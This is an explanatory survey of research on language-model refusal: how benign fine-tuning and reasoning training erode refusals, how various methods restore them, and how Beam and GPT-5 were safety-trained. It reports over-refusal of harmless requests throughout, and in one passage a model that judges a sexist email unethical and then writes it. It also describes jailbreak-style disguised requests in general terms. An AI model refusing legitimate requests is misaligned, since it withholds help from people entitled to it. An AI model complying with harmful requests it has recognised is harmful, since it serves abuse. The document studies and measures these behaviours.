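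The largest gains in H, up to 44 points, came on Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. At most 3% of the original answers to these requests were harmful, so RISA mostly replaced safe answers with refusals and prevented almost no harm.

RISA is better at adding refusals than at removing them, because a standard refusal always works but a model that has refused once may refuse again. On OR-Bench's harmless prompts, B fell from 55% to 46% for Qwen3-4B but rose from 4% to 8% for Llama. The method barely affected general ability, changing no GSM8K answers and at most 1.5% of answers on the science part of MMLU.

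The Arabic study also suggests that reading a model's internal state can substitute for some refusal training. Zbib and colleagues set a threshold on each model's refusal direction and blocked every prompt that scored above it. J was about three points higher with this method than with mixed training for Llama and both Qwen models, but eight to ten points lower for ALLaM and Fanar.

Unlike a probe, retraining can change how a model explains a refusal and whether it can answer a sensitive question well. RISA lets an operator adjust the threshold without retraining, but only where the operator controls the system that serves the answers. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can run the model without RISA.

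## Reasoning models and other later training: refusal lost and restored

A well-calibrated model can lose many of its refusals after further training on ordinary, harmless data. In one test, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before such training and 34% to 59% after a short round of it on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers. Training a model to reason step by step often has a similar effect. Researchers have found several ways to restore the lost refusals, but these usually increase false refusals, weaken reasoning, or both.

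### 138 further-trained chat models

The Llama figures come from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, published in November 2026. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight safety-tuned chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, retraining all the weights in 18 versions and using LoRA for the rest. Three of the five training sets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming), contain general instructions with answers. The other two, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions), contain tasks with definite answers.

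Of the 138 versions, 84 complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the original model did. These included 81 of the 90 versions trained on instruction data, but only three of the 48 trained on task data. The table shows the share of harmful requests that some of the models complied with.

| Model | Before | After instruction data | After task data |
|---|---|---|---|
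| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | not tested |
| Ministral-8B, LoRA | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B, LoRA | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% |

A plausible reason is that training on general instruction data teaches a model to do whatever a user asks, while training on exam questions teaches a narrower habit. But that can't be the whole explanation, because training on GSM8K raised OLMo 2's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Versions of the same model trained on the same data with different random seeds also differed by up to 26 points, so a developer who tests one training run can't assume the next will be as safe.

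The researchers did not test how often the further-trained models refused harmless requests, so we can't calculate J or tell whether the models became less selective or just less likely to refuse any request.

### Lost behaviour or lost knowledge

A model may refuse less after further training because it has lost its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or because it complies even though that distinction remains. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on each original model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the probes unchanged to the further-trained versions. Retraining the probes would not have shown whether the original signal still worked, because new probes could have found the same information stored in a different form.

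They read the activations at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the formatting that follows it, just before the answer begins. At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, even in a version of Ministral that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. The d′ between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests stayed at 97% to 113% of its original value.

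Just before the answer, however, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the separation, compared with 87% for the others. The separation shrank because the scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, which had stayed where they were. Versions whose harmful compliance had risen more tended to keep less of the separation (a rank correlation of −0.87).

These models seem to have lost the tendency to refuse more than the knowledge of what is harmful. If so, a developer only needs to reconnect that knowledge to refusing, which might explain why small amounts of safety data can repair them. The location of the change also fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety tuning mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

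This evidence is limited because a probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The near-perfect separation also came partly from drawing the harmful and harmless requests from different collections. On requests from other collections, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation, measured at the end of the request, so they may have lost some ability to recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm.

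In the original models, the signal just before the answer looked more like a readiness to refuse than a judgement of harm. A probe at that point flagged 97% to 99% of unfamiliar harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Further training that weakens this signal might therefore also reduce false refusals, although the study didn't test this.

### Tracing the loss to training examples

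If harmless data weakens refusal, some examples may weaken it more than others. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, October 2026) looked for such examples in Tülu 3's supervised training data. It calculated a compressed gradient for each example, which describes how training on it would change the model's weights, and compared it with the gradients of unsafe answers. If the two are similar, training on the example pushes the model in a similar direction to training on unsafe answers, even if its text looks harmless.

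Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples most similar to unsafe answers and called the remaining data SafeTulu. Training on it cut the attack success rate on disguised requests by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and mostly preserved or improved their general abilities. This filtering also worked better than having a language model judge which examples looked unsafe. The attack success rate doesn't measure whether these models also refused more harmless requests.

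The removed examples included failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and direct coding tasks. Earlier research that Reddy and colleagues cite found a similar pattern on a small scale. Training on 100 harmless examples, selected by their gradients, raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected examples included a disproportionate number of lists and mathematics questions.

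This is hard to reconcile with the results for GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic told as stories but left refusal intact in every model except OLMo 2. Perhaps the damage depends on the model and on the rest of the training data. The filter is also imprecise, so some of the examples it removed may have been harmless in every sense. Reddy and colleagues tested it on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. It scored an insecure example above a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

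### How reasoning training weakens refusal

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to turn an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model: supervised training on written reasoning, reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one. DeepSeek used distillation to make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training a small Qwen model on reasoning traces from its much larger R1.

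Most such traces restate a mathematics or programming problem and then work towards a solution. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* that a model trained on them treats a harmful request as one more problem to solve. They found that seven reasoning models could identify harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to, yet often complied with them. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B complied with 78% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests and refused none of XSTest's safe prompts.

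Asking a model to consider the user's intent first didn't solve the problem. When asked for a sexist email about a colleague, one small model reasoned that writing it would be unethical and illegal, then decided to write it anyway because the user had requested it.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model before and after reasoning training. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 requests from BeaverTails. After other researchers trained it on reasoning traces to make s1.1-32B, the rate rose to 60.4%.

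Writing out reasoning can itself make a model's answers less safe, apart from the effect of training. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe final answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the 0.6B model, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model, and from 16.4% to 18.9% in the 4B model. The 8B model's rise, from 18.3% to 20.0%, could be due to chance. These increases are much smaller than the 44-point increase for s1.1-32B, which suggests that training matters more than writing out the reasoning, though the models and requests differ.

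Reasoning training can also cause false refusals. Kini and colleagues asked models for a simple moral verdict on short, everyday scenarios. The instruction-tuned models refused 0.5% of these questions, while models trained on reasoning traces refused 82.7%. Distilled models in the same audit were instead too permissive, scoring 20% for safety on disguised requests, compared with 80% for their instruction-tuned counterparts.

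### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (October 2025), Yin, Leong and colleagues studied when refusal disappears by training a probe to predict whether a model would refuse and applying it at every point in the model's reasoning. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and other models with poor safety scores, the predicted chance of refusal rose, levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that refuse reliably, such as Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff.

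Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an immediate answer made the cliff smaller and the models more likely to refuse. This fits Latif and colleagues' finding that models gave unsafe answers more often with reasoning switched on.

It is less clear that these models intend to refuse right up to the last moment, as Yin and colleagues suggest. The probe learned refusal from harmful requests and compliance from ordinary conversations, so a high score during the reasoning could mean that the model has detected a harmful subject, not that it is about to refuse. Under either reading, the model detects something about the harm but doesn't act on it, and the change occurs just before the answer. The study of 138 further-trained models found its largest change at almost the same place.

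Yin and colleagues trained on the safety examples where the predicted chance of refusal dropped furthest. These examples made up 1.7% of the data and improved safety about as much as the full set.

### STAR-1 and SafePath

STAR-1 and SafePath are safety-tuning methods for reasoning models. STAR-1 consists of 1,000 carefully selected examples in which a model reasons about safety before it answers. This approach is related to training models to reason over a written policy. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested both methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in February 2026.

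| Model | Fulfilled harmful aims, stated directly | Fulfilled harmful aims, inferred | B on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.0% | 65.8% | 1.6% |
| With STAR-1 | 0% | 45.0% | 36.4% |
| With SafePath | 0% | 17.7% | 41.2% |

Both repairs stopped the model from fulfilling any directly stated harmful aim. They worked less well when the model had to infer the aim, and STAR-1 was the weaker of the two, leaving 45% of those answers unsafe. Both also made the model refuse more than a third of XSTest's safe prompts, which it had almost always answered before.

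The first column can't be converted into H, because Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five harm scores. Answers that gave partial help counted as safe. This probably makes the original model look safer than it was, since In and colleagues, who judged more strictly, found that it complied with 78% of JailbreakBench's requests.

In their test, STAR-1 lowered that 78% to 9% and raised B from 0% to 30%. If every answer that didn't comply counts as a refusal, J rose from 22 points to 61. But d′ went from about 2.1 to 1.9, using the usual correction for a rate of zero, so a lower threshold for refusing could explain the whole gain in J.

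Larger models handled STAR-1 much better. After the same training, B was 64.0% for the 1.5B version of R1-Distill, 30.0% for the 7B, 10.4% for the 14B and 9.6% for the 32B. Meta's researchers had also found it harder to balance safety and false refusals in the smaller Llama 3 models.

### What safety tuning costs in reasoning

In March 2025, Huang and colleagues used the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that a model loses when developers restore its refusals. They trained s1.1-32B separately on 1,000 examples from each of two data sets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before each answer. Reasoning accuracy in the table is an average over competition mathematics, a broader mathematics set and GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions.

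| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal eliminated nearly all harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before any reasoning training. This is probably because 1,000 copies of the same short thought trained it to stop thinking early on every kind of question. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the original chat model. On a third model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA by eight points without making the answers any safer. Huang and colleagues didn't measure false refusals.

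"Safety Tax" suggests that the trade-off may be unavoidable when safety tuning follows reasoning training. Later results make that look too pessimistic. In "Safety Tax", training R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the DirectRefusal data set lowered its accuracy on GPQA from 55.6% to 40.4%. When In and colleagues trained the same model on the same data, its average on mathematics and programming fell only from 76.0% to 75.7%. The tests differ and the training settings may too, so the size of the tax evidently depends on more than the safety data.

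### R1-ALT

A method from In and colleagues changes the order of the model's reasoning. In April 2026, they trained R1-ALT to restate the request, judge in one sentence whether it is harmful, and then either stop or solve the problem. Their training set has only about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, picked at random from SafeChain. The model learns to continue with R1's full reasoning on harmless requests and to conclude that harmful ones need no further thought.

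The table compares methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Harmful compliance is an average over two sets of plain requests and four sets of disguised ones, B comes from XSTest, and reasoning accuracy covers mathematics and programming. For J, every answer that didn't comply again counts as a refusal.

| Safety training | Examples | Harmful compliance | B | J | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
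| None | 0 | 82.2% | 0% | 18 points | 72.6% |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 70.3% | 0.8% | 29 points | 62.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 6.8% | 29.2% | 64 points | 55.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 21.3% | 30.0% | 49 points | 71.2% |
| R1-ALT | 1,000 | 14.3% | 31.6% | 54 points | 69.5% |
| R1-ALT | 3,000 | 10.4% | 2.4% | 87 points | 70.5% |

With 1,000 examples, R1-ALT was only slightly more selective than STAR-1 and refused about as many safe prompts. With 3,000 examples, B fell to 2.4%, harmful compliance also fell, and reasoning accuracy dropped only about two points. d′ rose from about 1.5 to 3.2, so the additional data apparently improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones. An 8B model based on Llama had similar results, with 4.7% harmful compliance, a B of 2.4% and no loss of reasoning accuracy.

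The share of harmless examples in the training data had a large effect. With none, the 7B model refused 84.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. With 500 out of 1,000, it refused only 2%, but it complied with 73.4% of harmful requests, nearly as many as before the training. In the Arabic experiments, by contrast, most models needed 95% harmless data. The difference may arise because each harmless example here includes a long reasoning trace and each harmful one only a few sentences, so the harmless examples make up far more of the training text.

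In and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that all three steps are essential. Dropping the harm assessment more than doubled the 7B model's harmful compliance, to 31.5%. Dropping the restatement of the request made the same model safer, less prone to false refusals and slightly better at reasoning. The restatement helped only the 8B model's reasoning, by 3.5 points.

### SAVeR²

In *SAVeR²* (November 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues tried to avoid the safety tax by controlling each training step. They began with brief supervised training on 100 prompts from STAR-1, then used reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored responses on whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content, whether the two agreed, and whether the answer offered useful advice.

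At each step, training calculates one update that would improve safety, gₛ, and another that would improve reasoning, gᵣ. If they pull in opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety update:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − [min(0, gₛ · gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖²] gᵣ

When the safety and reasoning updates conflict, the product gₛ · gᵣ is negative, and the corrected safety update g̃ₛ is at a right angle to the reasoning update. A very small step along g̃ₛ therefore neither helps nor hurts reasoning on the training problems. If the updates don't conflict, the safety update is unchanged. The guarantee is only approximate because real training steps are not infinitely small.

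The 7B model in the next table is again R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on about 2,000 examples. The safety column averages scores on plain and disguised versions of StrongREJECT's requests.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | B, XSTest | B, FalseReject | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.2% | 3% | 8% | 65.5% |
| With STAR-1 | 98.9% | 30% | 51% | 61.5% |
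| SAVeR² without harmless lookalikes | 99.6% | 42% | 65% | 64.8% |
| SAVeR² with harmless lookalikes | 96.5% | 10% | 39% | – |

When trained without lookalikes, SAVeR² preserved general ability better than STAR-1 but refused even more safe prompts. Adding lookalikes cut B on XSTest from 42% to 10% but made the model slightly less safe. The highest possible J, calculated from StrongREJECT and XSTest, rose from 58 to 86 points, compared with 69 for STAR-1. The model still refused 39% of the FalseReject test prompts, even though its harmless training examples came from the same data set.

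The best over-refusal result and the best reasoning result seem to come from different versions of the model. The safety scores reported alongside the 64.8% match those of the version that refused 42% of XSTest's safe prompts, so the 64.8% doesn't show how well the version with a B of 10% reasons. The effect of the gradient correction is also uncertain, because removing it lowered accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 93.1% to 90.6%, a difference that could be chance.

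Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter R1, using 15,000 examples. The share of safe answers on a test of reasoning safety rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. So the method reduced the tax but didn't remove it.

### ESPG and VibeThinker-3B

Latif and colleagues restored some safety with only 30 training prompts, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. Their method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies. At each step, it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores their answers, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. It also pulls the weights back towards their starting values to preserve the model's existing abilities. During training, the researchers use a system prompt to tell the model to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones,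 but they remove it for the final test.

After ESPG was applied to VibeThinker-3B, a small model with strong mathematical reasoning, its share of unsafe responses to 200 harmful requests fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, counting the visible reasoning as well as the answer. That is close to the 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B, the model VibeThinker's developers started from. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell by one problem, from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the term that pulls the weights back, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

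The test didn't include harmless requests, so B is unknown. The scoring penalised refusals of harmless training prompts, but 15 such prompts can't cover many kinds of lookalike. The result comes from a single training run, and the same Claude model scored the training and test answers. ESPG needs very few prompts, but it may still take a lot of compute, because the model had to write 90,000 answers during training.

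## Beam and GPT-5: safety training in large released models

The controlled experiments above mostly used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The AI companies Reflection and OpenAI have described safety training in much more capable released models. Reflection trained its Beam model to refuse requests labelled harmful and answer those labelled harmless. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded answers that were both safe and useful, so a refusal rate describes its behaviour less well.

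### Two teachers from one checkpoint

Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection released the weights on October 16, 2026 (Marshall, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, 2026). Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company trained the model.

Reflection trained two models, which it calls teachers, from one pretrained checkpoint. The agentic teacher specialised in coding, mathematics and long tasks with tools. The alignment teacher learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. Reflection then merged the two into the released model. Training them separately let the developers adjust safety in short runs, without repeating the very large run that taught coding.

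Safety data made up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's supervised examples, compared with 12% for Tülu 3. The teacher's safety examples are short, so they made up only about 0.2% of the text. Reflection doesn't give a total, so the absolute number of safety examples could still be large.

The training set includes plain harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless requests that resemble them. In each round, Reflection trained a model, searched for prompts that produced harmful answers or false refusals, and added those prompts to the next round's data. A model may well learn more from a small set of known failures than from a random sample of the same size.

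### Reasoning written with the policy in view

The supervised examples follow deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI developed for its reasoning models o1 and o3. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) summarises the steps. Developers give a model a request together with the relevant safety policy and tell it to consult the policy before answering. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out examples with unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The trained model therefore has to learn the rules instead of reading them in the prompt.

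In OpenAI's version, the reasoning refers to the policy. In one example, a user asks about getting away with shoplifting, and the reasoning identifies the rule the request would break before the model declines. Reflection added a step in which a separate model rewrites the reasoning to read as general deliberation about safety rather than recite rules.

Wang, Tu and colleagues' *STAR-1* also uses reasoning based on written policies. It made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refuse many more safe prompts, so reasoning from a policy doesn't guarantee good calibration. Reflection doesn't compare Beam with a version trained on refusals without reasoning, so it's unclear how much the reasoning helped.

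Some of Beam's training examples are conversations in which the assistant has already said something harmful. Reflection trained the model only on the last turn of these conversations, where the assistant stops and refuses. This addresses the weakness Qi and colleagues found in tuning that mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

### Five harmful tasks for each harmless one

The alignment teacher then went through reinforcement learning, with safety tasks making up 5% of the mixture. Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one and dropped those that the model already handled reliably. A judge model labelled each response and scored it by a simple rule:

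| Request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answered | Refused or redirected |
| Harmful | Refused or redirected | Answered |

A response redirects if it helps with a different goal, for example by offering safety resources. The judge also received any earlier turns and, for disguised requests, the original harmful request.

A model that refused everything would pass five sixths of these tasks. Reflection gives an equation for how reinforcement learning changes a behaviour, which helps to show why the ratio might matter:

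dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, ln[π/(1 − π)]. The value g is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant fitted to one training run. The behaviour becomes more common if g is positive and rarer if g is negative. Change is fastest when half of the responses show the behaviour and stops when all or none do, which is a good reason to drop tasks that the model already gets right.

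Reflection used the equation to predict bad habits such as unnecessary formatting, but it also applies to refusal. For refusing, g is positive on harmful tasks and negative on harmless ones. If the model could tell the two kinds apart perfectly, it could learn each response separately and the ratio would matter little. When it can't tell them apart, refusing earns a reward more often than answering does, so one would expect some extra false refusals.

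Other parts of the mixture worked against this. A separate reward for helpfulness penalised unwarranted refusals in ordinary conversation. Another 3% of the mixture taught the model to say when it doesn't know a fact. Son and colleagues found that this kind of training can sharply increase refusals of safe requests. Reflection knew of this risk and gave hedged answers the same partial reward as "I don't know" so the model would not learn that abstaining outright was always best.

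### Merging the teachers

Reflection merged the teachers by on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers on text that it writes itself. The student started from the same checkpoint as the teachers. It first trained on both teachers' supervised data, along with answers sampled from each of them. It then wrote new answers, and at every point in an answer one of the teachers supplied its probabilities for the next word fragment. Training reduced the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

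D = Σᵥ pₛ(v) · ln[pₛ(v) / pₜ(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next fragment v, where pₛ is the student's probability and pₜ the teacher's. D is zero when the two probabilities match for every fragment, and large when the student gives a high probability to a fragment that is very unlikely under the teacher. If the student begins to comply with a request that the teacher would refuse, D is high and training pushes the student towards refusing. This stage has no separate reward for safety.

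The alignment teacher supervised all the safety prompts, and the agentic teacher supervised coding and mathematics. Each teacher supervised about half of the instruction-following answers.

A merged model might act like one teacher or the other depending on the style of the prompt. Reflection calls this "split-braining" and tested for it by putting hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes needed strong cues before they showed behaviour associated with the alignment teacher. The test did not measure refusal, so it does not show whether Beam is less likely to refuse a harmful request that looks like a coding task.

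### Refusals after each stage

Reinforcement learning made the alignment teacher refuse or redirect 8.3% more harmful requests and answer 10.5% fewer harmless ones. Merging partly reversed both changes. Refusals and redirections of harmful requests fell by 4.4%, and answers to harmless requests rose by 9.9%. All four figures are relative changes, not percentage points.

Reflection doesn't publish the rates for the earlier stages, but they can be estimated by working backwards from the final ones.

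| Stage | Harmful refused or redirected | Harmless answered | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training (estimate) | 86% | 83% | 69 points | 2.0 |
| After reinforcement learning (estimate) | 93% | 74% | 67 points | 2.1 |
| After merging | 88.9% | 81.5% | 70 points | 2.1 |

The estimates assume that each change is relative to the previous stage and that all the rates come from the same version of the test. If so, reinforcement learning mostly lowered the model's threshold for refusing, and merging mostly raised it again. Together, the two stages increased refusals of harmful requests by about three points and reduced answers to harmless requests by about one point.

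Most of Beam's selectivity was therefore already present after supervised training. That fits the earlier evidence that a modest amount of safety data has a large effect, but the supervised stage included the safety examples, so these figures don't show what Beam would have done without them. The agentic teacher would be a useful comparison, because it came from the same checkpoint and apparently had no safety stage, but Reflection gives no refusal rates for it.

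It is unclear why merging made the model more willing to answer. If the student had copied the alignment teacher perfectly on safety prompts, its rates would have stayed the same. Perhaps the many coding and mathematics tasks, which almost never call for a refusal, made it more inclined to answer. Reflection saw the same reversal in several rounds of training, so it probably wasn't a chance result of one run. Tülu 3 also lost some of its refusals in training after its supervised stage.

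### A larger alignment teacher

In an early round, Reflection enlarged the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or recipe. In relative terms, over-refusal fell by 48.7% on a preliminary version of its test, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%.

The interpretation depends on the starting rates, which are unpublished. If the larger teacher had about the same rates as the released Beam, the smaller one would have refused about 92% of harmful requests and 36% of harmless ones. Enlarging the teacher would then have raised J from 56 points to 70 and d′ from about 1.7 to 2.1, a real improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But if the smaller teacher had refused 97% of harmful requests and only 4% of harmless ones, the same relative changes would leave d′ at 3.6, and a higher threshold for refusing could explain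 them entirely.

The first case seems more likely, because Beam still fails to answer 18.5% of the test's harmless requests. The first case also agrees with the earlier results for STAR-1 and Llama 3, in which false refusals were less of a problem in larger models. But size alone doesn't solve the problem, as Kim and Kim's 70B models showed.

### Beam's results on its own test

Reflection tested Beam with Iris Safety Evaluations, which it wrote itself. The conversational part covers 15 categories of harm, each with 60 single requests and 40 longer conversations, all written by people. About half of the conversations are adversarial, meaning the user tries to get around the model's refusals. Human annotators sorted each request into one of four levels, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful.

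Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The level of the request made a large difference:

| Requests | Harmful refused or redirected | Harmless answered | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 94.7% | 87.7% | 82 points | 2.8 |
| Gray areas | 83.4% | 70.8% | 54 points | 1.5 |

Beam failed to answer nearly three in ten of the harmless gray-area requests, which are plausibly legitimate but may call for limited detail or a safety warning. It answered about one in six of the harmful gray-area requests, which have an unclear purpose or a benign-sounding justification.

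Beam failed to answer about one in eight of even the clearly harmless requests. These requests all concern sensitive subjects, so ordinary users would see far fewer false refusals. Beam refused or redirected 3.4% of 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of those prompts are probably harmful, so not all of these refusals are mistakes. But Beam's developers also used WildChat prompts in training, which might make its refusal rate on them unusually low.

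Beam also seems cautious in biology. It refused to answer 4.9% of the time on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 advanced research questions. That was the second-highest refusal rate among 13 open models.

The judge model that labelled the conversational answers agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.5% of 600 responses. Lower-precision versions of Beam, which need less memory, refused or redirected 88.5% and 89.7% of harmful requests, so compression hardly affected this behaviour.

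### Beam compared with other open models

Reflection gave the same tests to 12 other open-weight models. It publishes their rates on harmful requests by category, so the first column here is a plain average over the categories. The last column comes from a different test, in which another model plays a malicious user who gives a tool-using model a legitimate task, then pursues a harmful aim over up to 15 turns.

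| Model | Harmful refused or redirected | WildChat refused or redirected | Harmful compliance with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | 3.4% | 14.5% |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.7% | 5.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.1% | 4.8% | 47.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 80.6% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| Inkling 1T | 79.1% | 2.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 76.2% | 3.2% | 12.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.8% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
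| Kimi K2.6 | 72.4% | 3.4% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 2.8% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46.5% | 2.7% | 52.7% |

The average for Qwen 3.8 Max omits copyright, the one category for which it has no result.

Beam had the highest average refusal rate, although Muse Glimmer refused more requests about biological weapons (87.4% against 83.3%) and nuclear weapons (91.5% against 87.8%). In conversations, the models' refusal rates differ by as much as 42 points on harmful requests, but by less than three points on WildChat. Evidently, one model can refuse many more harmful requests than another without being noticeably less useful for everyday questions.

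Reflection also describes Beam as lying on the "Pareto frontier", which means that no other model in the comparison did better on both harmful and harmless requests. This is not very informative here, because the model with the highest refusal rate on harmful requests is always on the frontier, even if it also refuses every harmless request. A useful comparison needs the rate at which each rival answered harmless requests, which Reflection gives only in a chart. Reflection acknowledges that Beam's rate is on the low side, so some rivals may well have a higher J.

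The comparison probably favours Beam for other reasons as well. Reflection wrote the test, used it throughout development to find regressions, and trained Beam with a scoring rule very similar to the test's. The rival models had no such advantage. The test also counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the answer is general and omits everything dangerous. Reflection calls this conservative, which is fair for a safety claim about Beam, but it can make a rival that gives careful partial answers look worse than it is.

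Results from conversations do not necessarily carry over to tool use. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused or redirected only 70.0% of harmful requests in conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of harmful compliance with tools. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did well in conversation but complied in nearly half of the scenarios with tools. Those scenarios leave out weapons of mass destruction and hacking, but that difference is unlikely to explain such large reversals.

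### Safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI proposed an alternative to sorting requests into those a model should answer and those it should refuse. Its researchers had found that o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse, relied too much on how a request was worded. Yuan and colleagues show two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. o3 answered the neutral version in full and flatly refused the blunter one, so one of the two responses was a mistake whether or not the details are dangerous.

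Many requests in biology and cybersecurity are dual-use, which means that the same answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the model can't determine which the user intends. A general explanation may be safe even when detailed instructions would not be.

Safe-completion training judges the answer. It keeps the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, but teaches the model to choose among three responses: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the total reward is their product:

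r = h · s

A seriously harmful answer has a safety score s of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe, but its helpfulness score h is near 0, so its reward is also near 0. A safe overview with an h of 0.6 would get a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing to a lawful alternative, so the model can still get a reward when it has to decline. Beam's rule, by contrast, gives a bare refusal of a harmful request the maximum score.

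OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse requests that sought or resembled advice on wrongdoing. Now it should consider whether an answer would make it materially easier to do harm, so it may describe common methods of car theft in general terms but not give usable instructions. If a user clearly states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still decline, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

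GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI trained this way. Yuan and colleagues note a similar idea in the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained to favor more helpful responses that still followed the policy.

### Refusal training and safe completions compared

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. The versions had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. The researchers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, two thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

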